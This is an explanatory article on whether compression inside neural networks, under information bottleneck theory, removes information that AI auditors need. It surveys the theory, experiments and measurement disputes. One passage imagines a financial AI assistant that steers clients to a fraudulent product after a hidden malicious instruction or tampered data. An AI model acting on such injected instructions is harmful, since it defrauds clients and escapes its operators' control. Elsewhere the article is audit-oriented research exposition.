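# Does compression inside neural networks discard information that audits need? The information bottleneck and its tests

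## What does it mean for a network to discard information that an audit needs?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output, such as a label or an answer, through a long series of arithmetic steps. A training process, rather than a person, sets the numbers in those steps, adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are good. The output is usually much smaller than the input. For example, a bank's model may take in a ten-page loan application and return "approve" or "refuse". As the network processes the application, most of its detail stops affecting the result, and some of it may no longer exist anywhere in the network.

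Discarding information can be a problem for an audit because auditors often ask about things that had no part in the network's task. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define AI audits as structured evaluations of how well models and methods meet specific standards, carried out to identify risks and improve transparency. Under the information bottleneck principle, which Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, trace to 1999, a representation should keep only the information about the input that predicts a target. If training pushes networks towards that ideal, they may discard information the auditor needs.

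### One prompt through a language model

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, predict how a text continues. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, by Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, uses the example "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", an unfinished sentence. A tokenizer first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, a second step transforms each vector separately, and the network adds each step's result to the existing vector.

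A network's weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Its activations are numbers it computes anew for each prompt. The vector of activations at a given layer is called a representation, or hidden state. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers, and its hidden state at each token position is a vector of 4,096 numbers.

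The prediction comes from the last token's vector, because only the last position can draw on the entire prompt. Multiplying that vector by one more matrix of weights gives the logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) has this as a formula:

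p(next token | prompt) = softmax(W_U · LN(h_L))

Here h_L is the final hidden state, LN is a rescaling step and W_U is the matrix. The system then samples one token from the probabilities, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes. To write a longer answer, the system adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

A correct continuation here would be "Lula", for Lula Mae Hardaway. To reach it in two steps, a model has to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder, whose name appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Yang and colleagues looked for signs of that middle step inside the network. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later found that Gemini 3 Pro could answer 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones with no written reasoning, given a prompt padded with the numbers from 1 to 300. The text of such an exchange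 doesn't record the steps in between, so any trace of them would be in the activations.

### Entropy, mutual information and a limit on later analysis

Claude Shannon's information theory, from the 1940s, supplies a way to count what a representation keeps. Its basic quantity is entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

Latham and Roudi (2009), in *Mutual information*, explain the formula for entropy, H(X), with a guessing game. Someone draws a value of X at random, and a guesser who knows the probabilities must find it by asking yes/no questions. With the best strategy, the guesser needs between H(X) and H(X) + 1 questions on average. Entropy is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a coin that always lands heads.

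Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one thing tells you about another, on average:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The last term is the uncertainty that remains about X once Y is known. Mutual information is symmetric, so Y provides as much information about X as X does about Y. It is zero only if the two are independent, so it detects every kind of dependence, including kinds an ordinary correlation coefficient would miss.

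Compression is lossy when different inputs can produce the same compressed version. For example, rounding to one decimal place turns both 0.31 and 0.34 into 0.3, so you can't tell from 0.3 alone which number it was. A map that always sends different inputs to different results is called injective, and it loses no information in principle, even if the results look strange.

The theorem that matters most for audits is the data processing inequality. Let Z be some fact about the input, T a representation of that input, and S anything that an analyst later computes from T alone, with or without the help of random numbers. Then S cannot hold more information about Z than T does. Latham and Roudi's proof fits on one line:

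I(Z;S) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) ≤ H(Z) − H(Z|T,S) = H(Z) − H(Z|T) = I(Z;T)

The inequality holds because seeing T as well as S cannot increase the average uncertainty about Z. The next step holds because S adds no information once T is known.

Layers process one another's results in turn, so the theorem applies all the way up a network. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, write it as a chain, with T₁ for the first layer, T₂ for the second and so on:

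I(X;X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ …

In a language model, each T in this chain has to stand for the vectors at all token positions together. Together, these vectors cannot gain information from one layer to the next, but the vector at a single position can, because attention brings in information from earlier tokens.

### What auditors ask

The audit question, Z, is the fact that an auditor wants to establish. Three examples cover much of the ground.

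An audit may need to determine whether a decision tracked a sensitive attribute, such as an applicant's race or sex. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that software is in one respect easier to audit than human recruiters, since an auditor can run as many test cases as they like. But Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical checks for discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning.

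An audit may also need to know which input caused a harmful output. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, imagine an AI assistant at a financial advice firm that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause might be a malicious instruction hidden in a prompt, a corrupted entry in the document store the assistant consults, tampered training examples, an update to the model, or a weak check on what the assistant may do. Several of these causes look alike from outside the system.

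The last question is whether a particular document was in the training data, which can matter in disputes over privacy and copyright. Membership inference is the technique for answering it from a model.

Ordinary training does not directly reward a network for keeping the facts an audit needs. A model trained to predict loan repayment is scored on its predictions, so its hidden layers retain an applicant's sex only if that information helps predict repayment or is correlated with something that does.

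### A network that keeps one bit of two

Suppose the input consists of two independent bits, A and B, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the task is to report A. The network's representation keeps only A, so the network does the task perfectly, and dropping B is desirable by the standard of the information bottleneck. But an auditor who needs B cannot recover it from the representation.

If A and B are independent, the auditor learns nothing about B from the representation. Uncertainty about B is 1 bit both before and after the auditor looks at A, so the mutual information is 0.

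Now suppose that A and B agree 90% of the time. The uncertainty that remains about B after seeing A is

H(B|A) = 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits

which leaves I(A;B) ≈ 0.53 bits. MacKay (2003), in a standard textbook on information theory, gets the same figure for the capacity of a noisy channel that flips one bit in ten. The arithmetic is identical, because A is in effect a copy of B with a tenth of its values flipped.

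Given a thousand such cases, an auditor who guesses that B equals A will be right in about 900 of them and will have no way to tell which 100 are wrong. Better tools cannot reduce this error rate, because Fano's inequality, which Xie sets out in lecture notes for a course at Duke University, gives a lower bound on the error rate of any estimation method. For a quantity with two equally likely values, the bound here is 10%, which the simple guess already achieves. The data processing inequality gives the corresponding limit in bits, which is that no analysis of the representation alone can recover more than 0.53 bits of information about B.

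An auditor with a saved copy of the input can read the full bit B directly from it, whether or not A and B are related. This does not violate the theorem, which covers only what someone computes from T. The input is an additional source, and MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Information measures* include a proof that adding a source never lowers the information available.

| What the auditor holds | Bits about B if A and B are independent | Bits about B if they agree 90% of the time |
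|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The representation (A only) | 0 | 0.53 |
| A saved copy of the input | 1 | 1 |

The example also shows that discarding an attribute does not guarantee fairness. Let A = 1 mean that the bank approves a loan, and let B mark which of two groups the applicant belongs to. In the 90% case, the bank approves 90% of one group and 10% of the other, even though the network discards B and bases its decision on A alone. To discover this, the auditor needs each applicant's group membership alongside the decision. The network's representation cannot supply group membership, so it has to come from the saved applications or another source.

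### Where information can go missing

The two-bit network loses B on the way from input to representation. In a real system there are four places where a loss of this kind could happen:

- From training data to weights. Training boils a large body of text down to a fixed set of numbers, and a given document may leave no detectable mark on them.
- From input to activations. This is the loss that the information bottleneck theory is about, and the one in the example.
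- From activations to outputs. The final hidden state in Gaperon has 4,096 numbers, and what comes out is one token. Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of either variable, so a single token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits about anything.
- From the run to the records. Activations sit in the memory of the processor that computes them, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that new data may overwrite them within a single request. The full text that the model received usually disappears too, unless someone logged it.

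An auditor may fail to find information in a representation for three different reasons. One is that the information is absent. For example, a representation that encodes only A contains no information about B if A and B are independent. No tool can extract B from that representation, so the auditor can only get it from a copy further upstream.

The information may also be present but hard to read. Suppose A and B are independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the representation holds A together with a second bit that is 1 whenever A and B differ. Neither stored bit alone carries any information about B, so an auditor who inspects them one at a time will report 0 bits. An auditor who compares the two can work out B every time. The map from input to representation is injective, so no information is lost and the auditor needs a better reader. "Usable information" means the information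 a reader of limited power can extract, as opposed to all that is present.

Information can also be unavailable to an audit because nobody saved the activations. The hidden states may have contained the answer in an easily readable form while the model ran. Better tools for reading activations can't recover that answer unless someone can reproduce the activations by running the saved input through the same model.

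### Three kinds of access

How much of this an auditor can check depends on the access the system's owner grants. Casper and colleagues borrow three terms for levels of access from software testing. Black-box access lets an auditor choose inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited access to the system's internals, such as some of the activations or next-token probabilities. White-box access gives the auditor the full system, including its weights and activations, and lets them train it further.

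*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms in the same way, but other papers differ. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call access "grey-box" when an investigator has a deployed system's logs, prompts and tool records but not the model's weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts logs and training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box", which even white-box access does not include.

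White-box access lets an auditor examine a network's hidden states as well as its output, but only for inputs the auditor can supply. It does not recover the prompt behind last month's incident if nobody kept it, and it typically does not include the training data. Most outsiders have less access than this. Charnock and colleagues report that companies often restrict external evaluators to black-box access. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's imagined case, the regulator starts with only the reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over, and later learns that the provider has already updated the model.

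## What does the information bottleneck theory say a network will throw away?

A recording of speech contains far more information than a transcript of the words. A speech recogniser can do without most of the extra information, but a system for identifying speakers needs the sound of the voice. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, use this example to argue that we must know what a summary is for before we can decide what it should keep. In older theory on lossy compression, the engineer had to supply a measure of how bad each kind of error is, and nobody knows the right measure for speech. The information bottleneck method instead uses a second variable, the target Y, and defines relevant information as whatever in the input X helps to predict Y.

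### The objective

Let T be a representation computed from X, possibly with some randomness. The method looks for the rule p(t|x), the probability of giving input x the code t, that minimises

I(X;T) − βI(T;Y)

The objective penalizes information T holds about the input X and rewards information it holds about the target Y. The number β sets their relative weight, so that one bit about Y offsets β bits about X. At β = 0, there is no reward for prediction, and the best rule gives every input the same code. That rule remains the best up to β = 1, because T cannot hold more information about Y than about X, so the reward cannot exceed the penalty. As β grows, finer distinctions between inputs add more reward than penalty.

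Solving the problem for every β and plotting I(T;Y) against I(X;T) gives a curve of the best trade-offs in the information plane. No representation lies above it. The curve starts at zero and levels off at I(X;Y), which is all the information the input contains about the target. Its slope at each point is 1/β. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy note that each additional bit about the input adds less information about the target.

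Papers differ on which term they multiply by β. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) multiplies I(X;T) by it, so a large β means heavy compression there but light compression in the 1999 formula.

### Which inputs the best rule merges

Tishby and colleagues proved that the best rule satisfies this equation:

p(t|x) = [p(t) / N(x,β)] · exp(−β · D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)])

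The term p(y|x) is the correct prediction for input x, meaning the probability of each target value given that input. The term p(y|t) is the average prediction over all inputs that share the code t. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. The exponential converts this divergence into a weight between 0 and 1, which falls off faster when β is larger. The factor p(t) gives more weight to codes already in frequent use, and N(x,β) rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1.

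Suppose a loan applicant has a 90% chance of repaying, and two equally common codes are available. Applicants with the first code repay 90% of the time on average, and applicants with the second repay 50% of the time. The divergence is 0 for the first code and about 0.37 for the second, using natural logarithms. The applicant is about 40 times as likely to get the first code as the second at β = 10, and about twice as likely at β = 2.

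The right-hand side depends on the input x only through its prediction p(y|x). Two inputs with the same prediction therefore get the same code probabilities, and nobody can tell them apart by reading T, however much they differ in other ways.

The equation is circular, since p(t) and p(y|t) depend on the rule p(t|x). Tishby and colleagues solve it by starting from a guess and updating the three quantities in turn. They proved that this procedure converges, but not that it always reaches the same answer. The procedure also requires the full joint distribution of X and Y, which nobody has for photographs or text.

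The limiting case is called a minimal sufficient representation. A representation T is sufficient if it keeps all the information the input X contains about the target Y, so that I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). The input itself is trivially sufficient. A sufficient representation is minimal if it has the smallest possible I(X;T). It then puts inputs in the same group exactly when they have the same prediction p(y|x). Merging two groups would lose information about the target, and splitting one would add bits that don't help prediction. The bottleneck relaxes this ideal by allowing random codes and letting T lose some information about Y in exchange for a shorter description.

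### What remains of the audit question

In a minimal sufficient representation, the audit question Z survives only as far as the predictions vary with it. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, proved a version of this for what they call nuisances, which affect the input but are independent of the target, such as the angle of a photograph in a task of naming the object. For a nuisance Z and a sufficient T, they show that

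I(Z;T) ≤ I(X;T) − I(X;Y)

When the label is a function of the input, a minimal T brings the right-hand side to zero, and the nuisance disappears completely.

Facts that interest auditors are seldom independent of the label. A short argument extends the bound to any fact Z about the input:

I(Z;T) ≤ I(Z;Y) + I(Z;T|Y) ≤ I(Z;Y) + I(X;T|Y) = I(Z;Y) + [I(X;T) − I(T;Y)]

Here I(Z;T|Y) is the information T adds about Z once the label is known. The first step holds because adding the label to T cannot reduce the information about Z. The second holds because T comes from X alone, so it cannot add more about Z than it adds about X. The last step subtracts T's bits about the label from its total bits about the input. The bracketed difference is the surplus, meaning the bits T holds about the input that carry no information about the label. T can therefore carry more information about Z than the label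 does by at most the size of that surplus.

If the label is a function of the input and T keeps only the label, the surplus is zero and I(Z;T) falls to I(Z;Y). A related theorem in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) is that once the target is known, no other factor in the data influences a minimal representation of that target.

Take a bank that receives equal numbers of applications from four postcodes, so that an applicant's postcode is worth 2 bits. High earners make up 90% of applicants in the first postcode, 50% in the second and third, and 10% in the fourth. The bank approves exactly the high earners, and a network learns to reproduce its decisions. The minimal representation is then the decision itself, and what remains of the postcode is

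I(Z;T) = I(Z;Y) = 1 − (0.47 + 1 + 1 + 0.47)/4 ≈ 0.27 bits

An auditor who guesses postcodes from this representation will be right 45% of the time, compared with 25% for blind guessing. The second and third postcodes look exactly alike, because their applicants have the same approval rate.

Now suppose the target is repayment, and that 90% of high earners and 60% of low earners repay, wherever they live. Because the two income bands lead to different predictions, the minimal representation keeps the income band, and with it the same 0.27 bits about postcode. Repayment itself is partly luck and carries only about 0.03 bits about postcode. So when the target is noisy, even a minimal representation can reveal more about Z than the target does.

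Small differences in the predictions can greatly change how much information a representation has to keep. Suppose that within each income band the chance of repayment also varies by postcode, in steps of one percentage point. All eight combinations of income and postcode now have different predictions, so an exactly sufficient representation has to keep all 2 bits. But a bit used to separate applicants with an 89% chance from those with a 90% chance adds only about 0.0002 bits of information about repayment. At β = 100 the best rule still separates the income bands but merges the postcodes within each, which leaves the auditor with 0.27 bits again.

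When the label is a function of the input, varying β no longer produces a range of trade-offs between compression and prediction. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, proved that a copy of the label is optimal for every β above 1 in the 1999 formula. The curve rises in a straight line to that point and is flat after it. They also found that the points on the rising line have trivial solutions, such as a T that copies the label with some probability and otherwise outputs a constant. So a representation can be optimal without grouping the inputs in any meaningful way.

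### From one summary to a stack of layers

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, extended the 1999 method to neural networks by treating each layer as a separate T. The data processing inequality implies that higher layers cannot recover information about the target that a lower layer loses. They proposed that each layer would ideally keep as much information as possible about Y and as little as possible about the layer below it. Moving up the network would then resemble lowering β step by step. An analyst could plot each layer in the information plane and see how far it is from the best trade-off.

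Tishby and Zaslavsky concluded that compression is necessary for generalisation, meaning good performance on new inputs. A network learns from a limited sample of n examples, so its estimate of I(T;Y) can be wrong. In the bound they use, the possible error grows in proportion to the number of effective codes, roughly 2 to the power I(X;T), and shrinks only with the square root of n. Each extra bit kept about the input therefore doubles the possible error, and offsetting that takes four times as many examples. But the bound covers only the worst case, so it does not show that a network that keeps more information will perform worse. Alomrani (2021), in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory*, points to invertible networks, which lose no information about their inputs and still perform very well.

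Alomrani also objects that many modern networks have shortcuts that carry a layer's input around it, which breaks the chain of layers. Achille and Soatto answer that the chain still holds between whole blocks if each block includes its shortcut. The data processing inequality then still applies from block to block, although shortcuts make it easier for details of the input to reach the upper layers.

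The 2015 paper contains no experiments. Tishby and Zaslavsky wrote that there was "no reason to believe" that the training methods of the time would reach the optimal point, and they called for new ones.

### The 2017 experiment

Two years later, in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) made the much bolder claim that ordinary training is enough to bring the layers to the curve.

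The experiment used a problem small enough to count every case. Each input was a string of 12 bits, representing 12 points spread over a sphere, so there were 4,096 possible inputs, all equally likely. The label was 0 or 1 and depended only on features of the pattern that rotating the sphere doesn't change. Rotations sort the 4,096 inputs into 64 groups, so an ideal representation needs at most 6 of the input's 12 bits of information. A little randomness in the labels left I(X;Y), the mutual information between input and label, at about 0.99 bits.

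The networks had up to seven fully connected layers, with widths of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. Each neuron applied the tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained the networks by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each small batch of examples. The training aimed only to reduce cross-entropy, the standard penalty for giving the correct label a low probability, and did not explicitly reward compression.

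Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided each neuron's range into 30 equal bins and recorded which bins each of the 4,096 inputs fell into. From those counts they calculated I(X;T) and I(T;Y) for every layer throughout training. They did this for 50 networks with different starting weights and training samples.

The layers moved through the information plane in two phases, and all 50 networks followed similar paths. In the fitting phase, which lasted a few hundred passes through the training data, the layers gained information about the label. In the compression phase, which took up most of the roughly 10,000 passes, they lost information about the input. When the training sample covered 85% of the possible inputs, information about the label mostly kept rising during compression. When the sample covered only 5%, the layers lost information about the label too, so compression did not reliably preserve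 the information the task needed.

Deeper networks learned much faster. A network with one hidden layer had still not reached a good I(T;Y) after 10,000 passes, while one with six hidden layers got there within 400. For each trained layer, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby also searched for the β whose optimal rule p(t|x) best matched the layer's behaviour. The layers were very close to the theoretical curve, and the matching β fell with depth, consistent with the 2015 proposal.

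Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attribute the compression to noise. Each batch of examples gives a slightly different estimate of how the weights should change. Until about pass 350, the average change was much larger than the variation between batches. After that the variation dominated, and the switch coincided with the bend in the layers' paths. They argue that the weights then drift at random among settings that keep the training error low, and that this drift maximises entropy. This would raise H(X|T), the remaining uncertainty about the input, and so lower I(X;T).

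The argument is weakest where it claims that randomly drifting weights cause a network to lose information about its inputs. Alomrani observes that no derivation supports this claim, and the fact that the two happen at the same time is weak evidence that one causes the other. The experiment was also narrow. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw the same two phases with a second artificial rule, but on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, they measured only the noise in the gradients and inferred that compression would follow. Other researchers have since disputed whether the compression phase is general and whether the binned figures measure a loss of information.

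If the claim held for networks in general, training would remove information such as an applicant's postcode from an ordinary classifier, except what the classifier needed for its predictions. This would happen without anyone deciding that it should.

### Making the loss real by design

Engineers can also build compression into a network. Alemi and colleagues developed a practical training method based on the bottleneck, called the deep variational information bottleneck, which adds noise and a penalty to a classifier.

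The network adds the noise when it produces the representation, T. For each input, the first part of the network outputs the centre and spread of a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution), and T is a random draw from that distribution. Where the distributions for two inputs overlap, the same T could have come from either, and no analysis of T can settle which.

The penalty is needed because I(X;T) and I(T;Y) are too hard to compute exactly for images. Training minimises a substitute, averaged over the examples:

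−log q(y|t) + β · D[p(t|x) ‖ r(t)]

The first term is the usual classification loss, where q is the probability that the second part of the network gives to the correct label. Lowering this loss raises a lower bound on I(T;Y). In the second term, r is a fixed Gaussian, the same for every input, and the clouds' average divergence from it is an upper bound on I(X;T). The easiest way to reduce this penalty is to make the clouds for different inputs more alike. If they all matched r exactly, T would contain no information about the input.

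On MNIST, the method cut the error rate from 1.38% to 1.13%. The best results came when the representation held roughly 10 to 100 bits of information about each image. When β was too large, the representation held fewer than the 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten digits, and the error rate rose sharply.

On ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a classifier can be accurate while keeping little information about each image. Alemi and colleagues worked from the features of an existing network that scored 80.4% on its own, and reached 80.12% accuracy with about 45 bits per image. The same design without the compression penalty used more than 10,000 bits and reached 78.87%. The bottleneck also gave some protection against an attack that altered images until the network labelled them "soccer ball". The attack succeeded every time on the ordinary networks and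 on 17 of 30 images with the bottleneck. So a developer might adopt such a method for accuracy or security and lose audit information as a side effect.

Naming one of 1,000 classes takes about 10 bits, so roughly 35 of the 45 bits could still describe other things in the photograph. The penalty does not determine which things. Alemi and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier one, the variational fair autoencoder, in which the user specifies the sensitive attributes to remove. Their method finds irrelevant detail automatically, but it cannot distinguish detail that an auditor will want from the rest.

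They also mention that when the clouds within each class overlap heavily, an outsider would find it hard to work out which input image a representation came from. In a version for MNIST with only two numbers in the representation, the network still classified about 96% of digits correctly at a setting with this much overlap.

### Does ordinary training aim at the optimum?

The equation for p(t|x), the curve and the bound on I(Z;T) are theorems. The equation and the curve describe optimal representations, and the bound applies to any representation. None of them implies that an ordinary network reaches the optimum. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy call that claim a working assumption and add that nobody has established a rigorous connection between measured compression and performance on new inputs.

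One reason to doubt the assumption is that the cross-entropy loss has no term for I(X;T). Kolchinsky and colleagues show this, and also that minimising the loss raises a lower bound on I(T;Y). If the label is a function of the input, every representation that keeps the full label can score equally well, from a bare copy of the label to a copy of the whole input. Any tendency towards the smaller representation therefore has to come from something other than the loss, such as noise in the training process or the shape of the network.

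Kolchinsky and colleagues tried this on MNIST with a noisy hidden layer of two neurons. Under the ordinary loss, the network's predictions on its training data were nearly perfect, and the layer held about 11.5 bits about each image, though identifying the digit takes only 3.3. The remaining 8 or so bits could hold other facts about the image. When they added even a small penalty on I(X;T), the layer's activations collapsed into ten compact clusters, one for each digit. They say their theorems neither prove nor disprove the idea that gradient noise favours compression.

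Achille and Soatto defend that idea differently. They argue that stochastic gradient descent limits how much information the weights hold about the training data, and they derive bounds linking that quantity to the information in the activations. Their argument is more developed than the one from drifting weights, but it still relies on noise, and most networks add none to their activations when in use.

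For an ordinary classifier that always gets the label right, the theorems give only a range for how much information each layer holds about the audit question. The minimum is I(Z;Y) bits, because the label can be worked out from the layer, and the maximum is the amount the input holds. In the bank example, a layer could hold anywhere from 0.27 to 2 bits about an applicant's postcode.

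## Have experiments found that networks compress their inputs?

Experiments have found a compression phase in some networks and not in others, and much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measured information. In most ordinary networks, the true amount of information that a hidden layer holds about the input hardly changes during training, but the distance between activations for similar inputs does change.

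### The dispute over the compression phase

The dispute began with *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019). Saxe and colleagues first reran the 2017 experiment with the original code and saw the same two phases. They then replaced tanh in the hidden layers with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Many practical networks already used ReLU. The measured information about the input now rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, with no compression phase.

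Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby responded to an early version of Saxe and colleagues' paper during its public review in 2017. Lorenzen and colleagues report that the pair accused Saxe's group of not knowing how to estimate mutual information and presented a ReLU network that did go through both phases. The choice of bins is less obvious for ReLU because its activations have no upper limit. Saxe and colleagues divided the range up to the largest activation in the whole training run into 100 equal bins.

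In response, Saxe and colleagues tried two methods that do not need bins. One places a small Gaussian cloud around each activation vector and measures how much the clouds overlap. The other uses the distance from each vector to its nearest neighbours. With both methods, tanh layers compressed and ReLU layers did not, and the cloud method gave the same result on MNIST. The pattern also held for two less common functions: softsign, which levels off at both ends like tanh but more gradually, compressed modestly, and softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, did not compress.

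Other researchers did find compression with ReLU. Noshad and colleagues applied a new estimator they had built to the ReLU case and saw both phases. Geiger (2020) reports in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* that Chelombiev and colleagues saw compression in some ReLU networks, depending on the random starting weights, but not on average. Compression also appeared when they used weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small.

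Geiger's review lists 20 sets of results, including those from 2017. Six showed compression, five did not, and nine were mixed. He warns that results from different estimators do not really contradict each other, because their plots show different quantities under the same axis labels.

### Why the true figure hardly moves

An ordinary network is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activations. If its inputs also vary continuously, the mutual information between the input and a layer is usually infinite. A strictly increasing function such as tanh gives a different result for every number, so one exact activation could identify one input among infinitely many.

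When the set of inputs is finite, the information a layer holds about its input is also finite, but usually constant. In the 2017 experiment, no layer could hold more than the 12 bits needed to identify one of the 4,096 inputs. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that with an activation function like tanh, almost every possible setting of the weights sends different inputs to different activations, even in layers with very few neurons. With exact arithmetic, each layer would hold all 12 bits before, during and after training.

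Any measured fall in information about the input must therefore come from the bins or noise that the researchers added. Suppose a tanh neuron has an activation of 0.9991 for one loan applicant and 0.9996 for another. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used 30 bins, each about 0.067 wide, and the top bin ran from about 0.933 to 1. Both activations fall into that bin, so the calculation treats the two applicants as identical for this neuron.

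But the network computes with the unbinned values. Its next layer receives 0.9991 in one case and 0.9996 in the other, and a weight of 1,000 would turn that difference into 0.5. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent more than 8,000 other values between those two inputs.

The information measured by binning falls during training because the weights grow. A tanh neuron applies tanh to a weighted sum of its inputs, and if the sum is above about 1.7, the output lands in the top bin. Saxe and colleagues calculated the effect exactly for a single neuron whose input follows a bell curve. As the weight increased, the activations spread over more bins and the measured information rose. It then fell towards 1 bit as nearly all the activations ended up in the top or bottom bin. With ReLU, half of the inputs gave 0 and the activations from the other half spread over more and more bins, so the measured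 information kept rising.

These measurements can make tanh appear to compress and ReLU appear not to, even though only ReLU merges different sums in exact arithmetic. ReLU turns every negative sum into 0, while tanh gives each sum a distinct output.

The choice of bins also affects whether the same network appears to compress. When Saxe and colleagues made the bins narrower near −1 and 1, compression disappeared from most layers of the tanh network. When they used a separate bin for every number the computer could represent, most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training. Information fell only in the smallest, highest layers near the very end of training, where activations were so close to −1 or 1 that the computer rounded them to the same number. This loss was real, but it came much later than the compression phase reported in 2017.

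Measured information also depends on the scale of the activations. In a linear neuron, one with no tanh or ReLU, dividing the incoming weight by ten and multiplying the outgoing weight by ten leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. But the neuron's activations now lie closer together, so bins or noise of a fixed size will merge more of them. Saxe and colleagues use a similar example to show that two networks can perform identically on new data and still have very different measured information.

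A layer's width also limits the binned estimate. Two neurons with 30 bins each have 900 possible combinations, so the estimate cannot exceed 9.8 bits. Geiger suggests this may explain why the binned estimates fell from layer to layer in the 2017 experiment, where each layer was narrower than the last. He cites another network in which the estimate rose when a wide layer followed a narrow one. The data processing inequality rules out such an increase for true mutual information.

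### What the measurements tracked

Goldfeld and colleagues made the network actually lose information by adding a small random number to each hidden neuron's output, both in training and in use. If two activations are close together relative to the noise, later layers cannot reliably distinguish them, so the mutual information is finite and can change. A small amount of noise barely affected accuracy. On MNIST, a network without noise made 50 errors on average, and one with noise of standard deviation 0.1 made 51.

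Their smallest example has one tanh neuron and four inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 share one label, and 3 has the other. The weight starts at zero, so all four activations are the same at first. As the weight grows, the activations spread out and carry more information about the input. The information then dips at around 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, as the three activations with the same label merge at the flat end of tanh.

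With four equally likely inputs, a neuron that responds differently to each one holds 2 bits of information about the input. Once it responds identically to −3, −1 and 1, it holds only the information in the label, about 0.81 bits. An auditor could then no longer tell from the neuron which of those three the input was.

Goldfeld and colleagues saw the same process in a noisy version of the 2017 network. In its three-neuron fifth layer, the information rose for the first 28 passes through the data. From about pass 80, activations for inputs of the same class began to cluster, and the information fell. Later in training, tanh pushed the clusters into opposite corners of the cube of possible values.

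Clustering can also occur without tanh. The information also fell in a version of the network with only linear neurons, and in a small example with leaky ReLU, which has no flat part. Saxe and colleagues explained the 2017 result well, but a function that flattens at both ends is only one cause of compression.

Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that in networks without noise, the binned figures had been tracking this clustering, since the mutual information itself could not change. They also examined a more realistic MNIST classifier with convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. When they kept only whether each activation was positive, almost every one of 10,000 images still had its own pattern in every layer throughout training, so the network remained nearly injective. Yet the later layers clustered the images, moving those of the same digit much closer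 together than those of different digits.

### Exact measurement

Lorenzen and colleagues avoided estimation by making the rounding part of the network. Their quantised networks round every activation to one of a limited number of values before passing it on. With 8 bits, each neuron has 256 possible values, so they could calculate I(X;T) exactly by counting. If a tanh neuron's values run from −1 to 1, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart, so 0.9991 and 0.9996 both become 1. Later layers then can't use that neuron to tell the two loan applicants apart.

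They trained these networks on the 2017 task for 8,000 passes and repeated the training 50 times for each activation function. The networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones.

| Layer | With tanh | With ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Fitting, then compression | Fitting, then compression |
| Last hidden layer | Fitting, then compression | Fitting, then a slight further rise in information about the input |
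| Earlier hidden layers | Almost constant, at a high level | Fitting, with little or no compression |

These results partly support both sides. Compression in the tanh network appeared in a setting with no measurement error, so it was not just an artefact of measurement. But it occurred only in the last two layers, and the ReLU network compressed only at its output.

Networks with 32 bits per activation lost almost no information between layers. With 4 bits, the networks lost more information and their plots looked like the original binned ones, but the networks also fitted the data less well. Lorenzen and colleagues take this as a sign that coarse bins miss information that the network needs.

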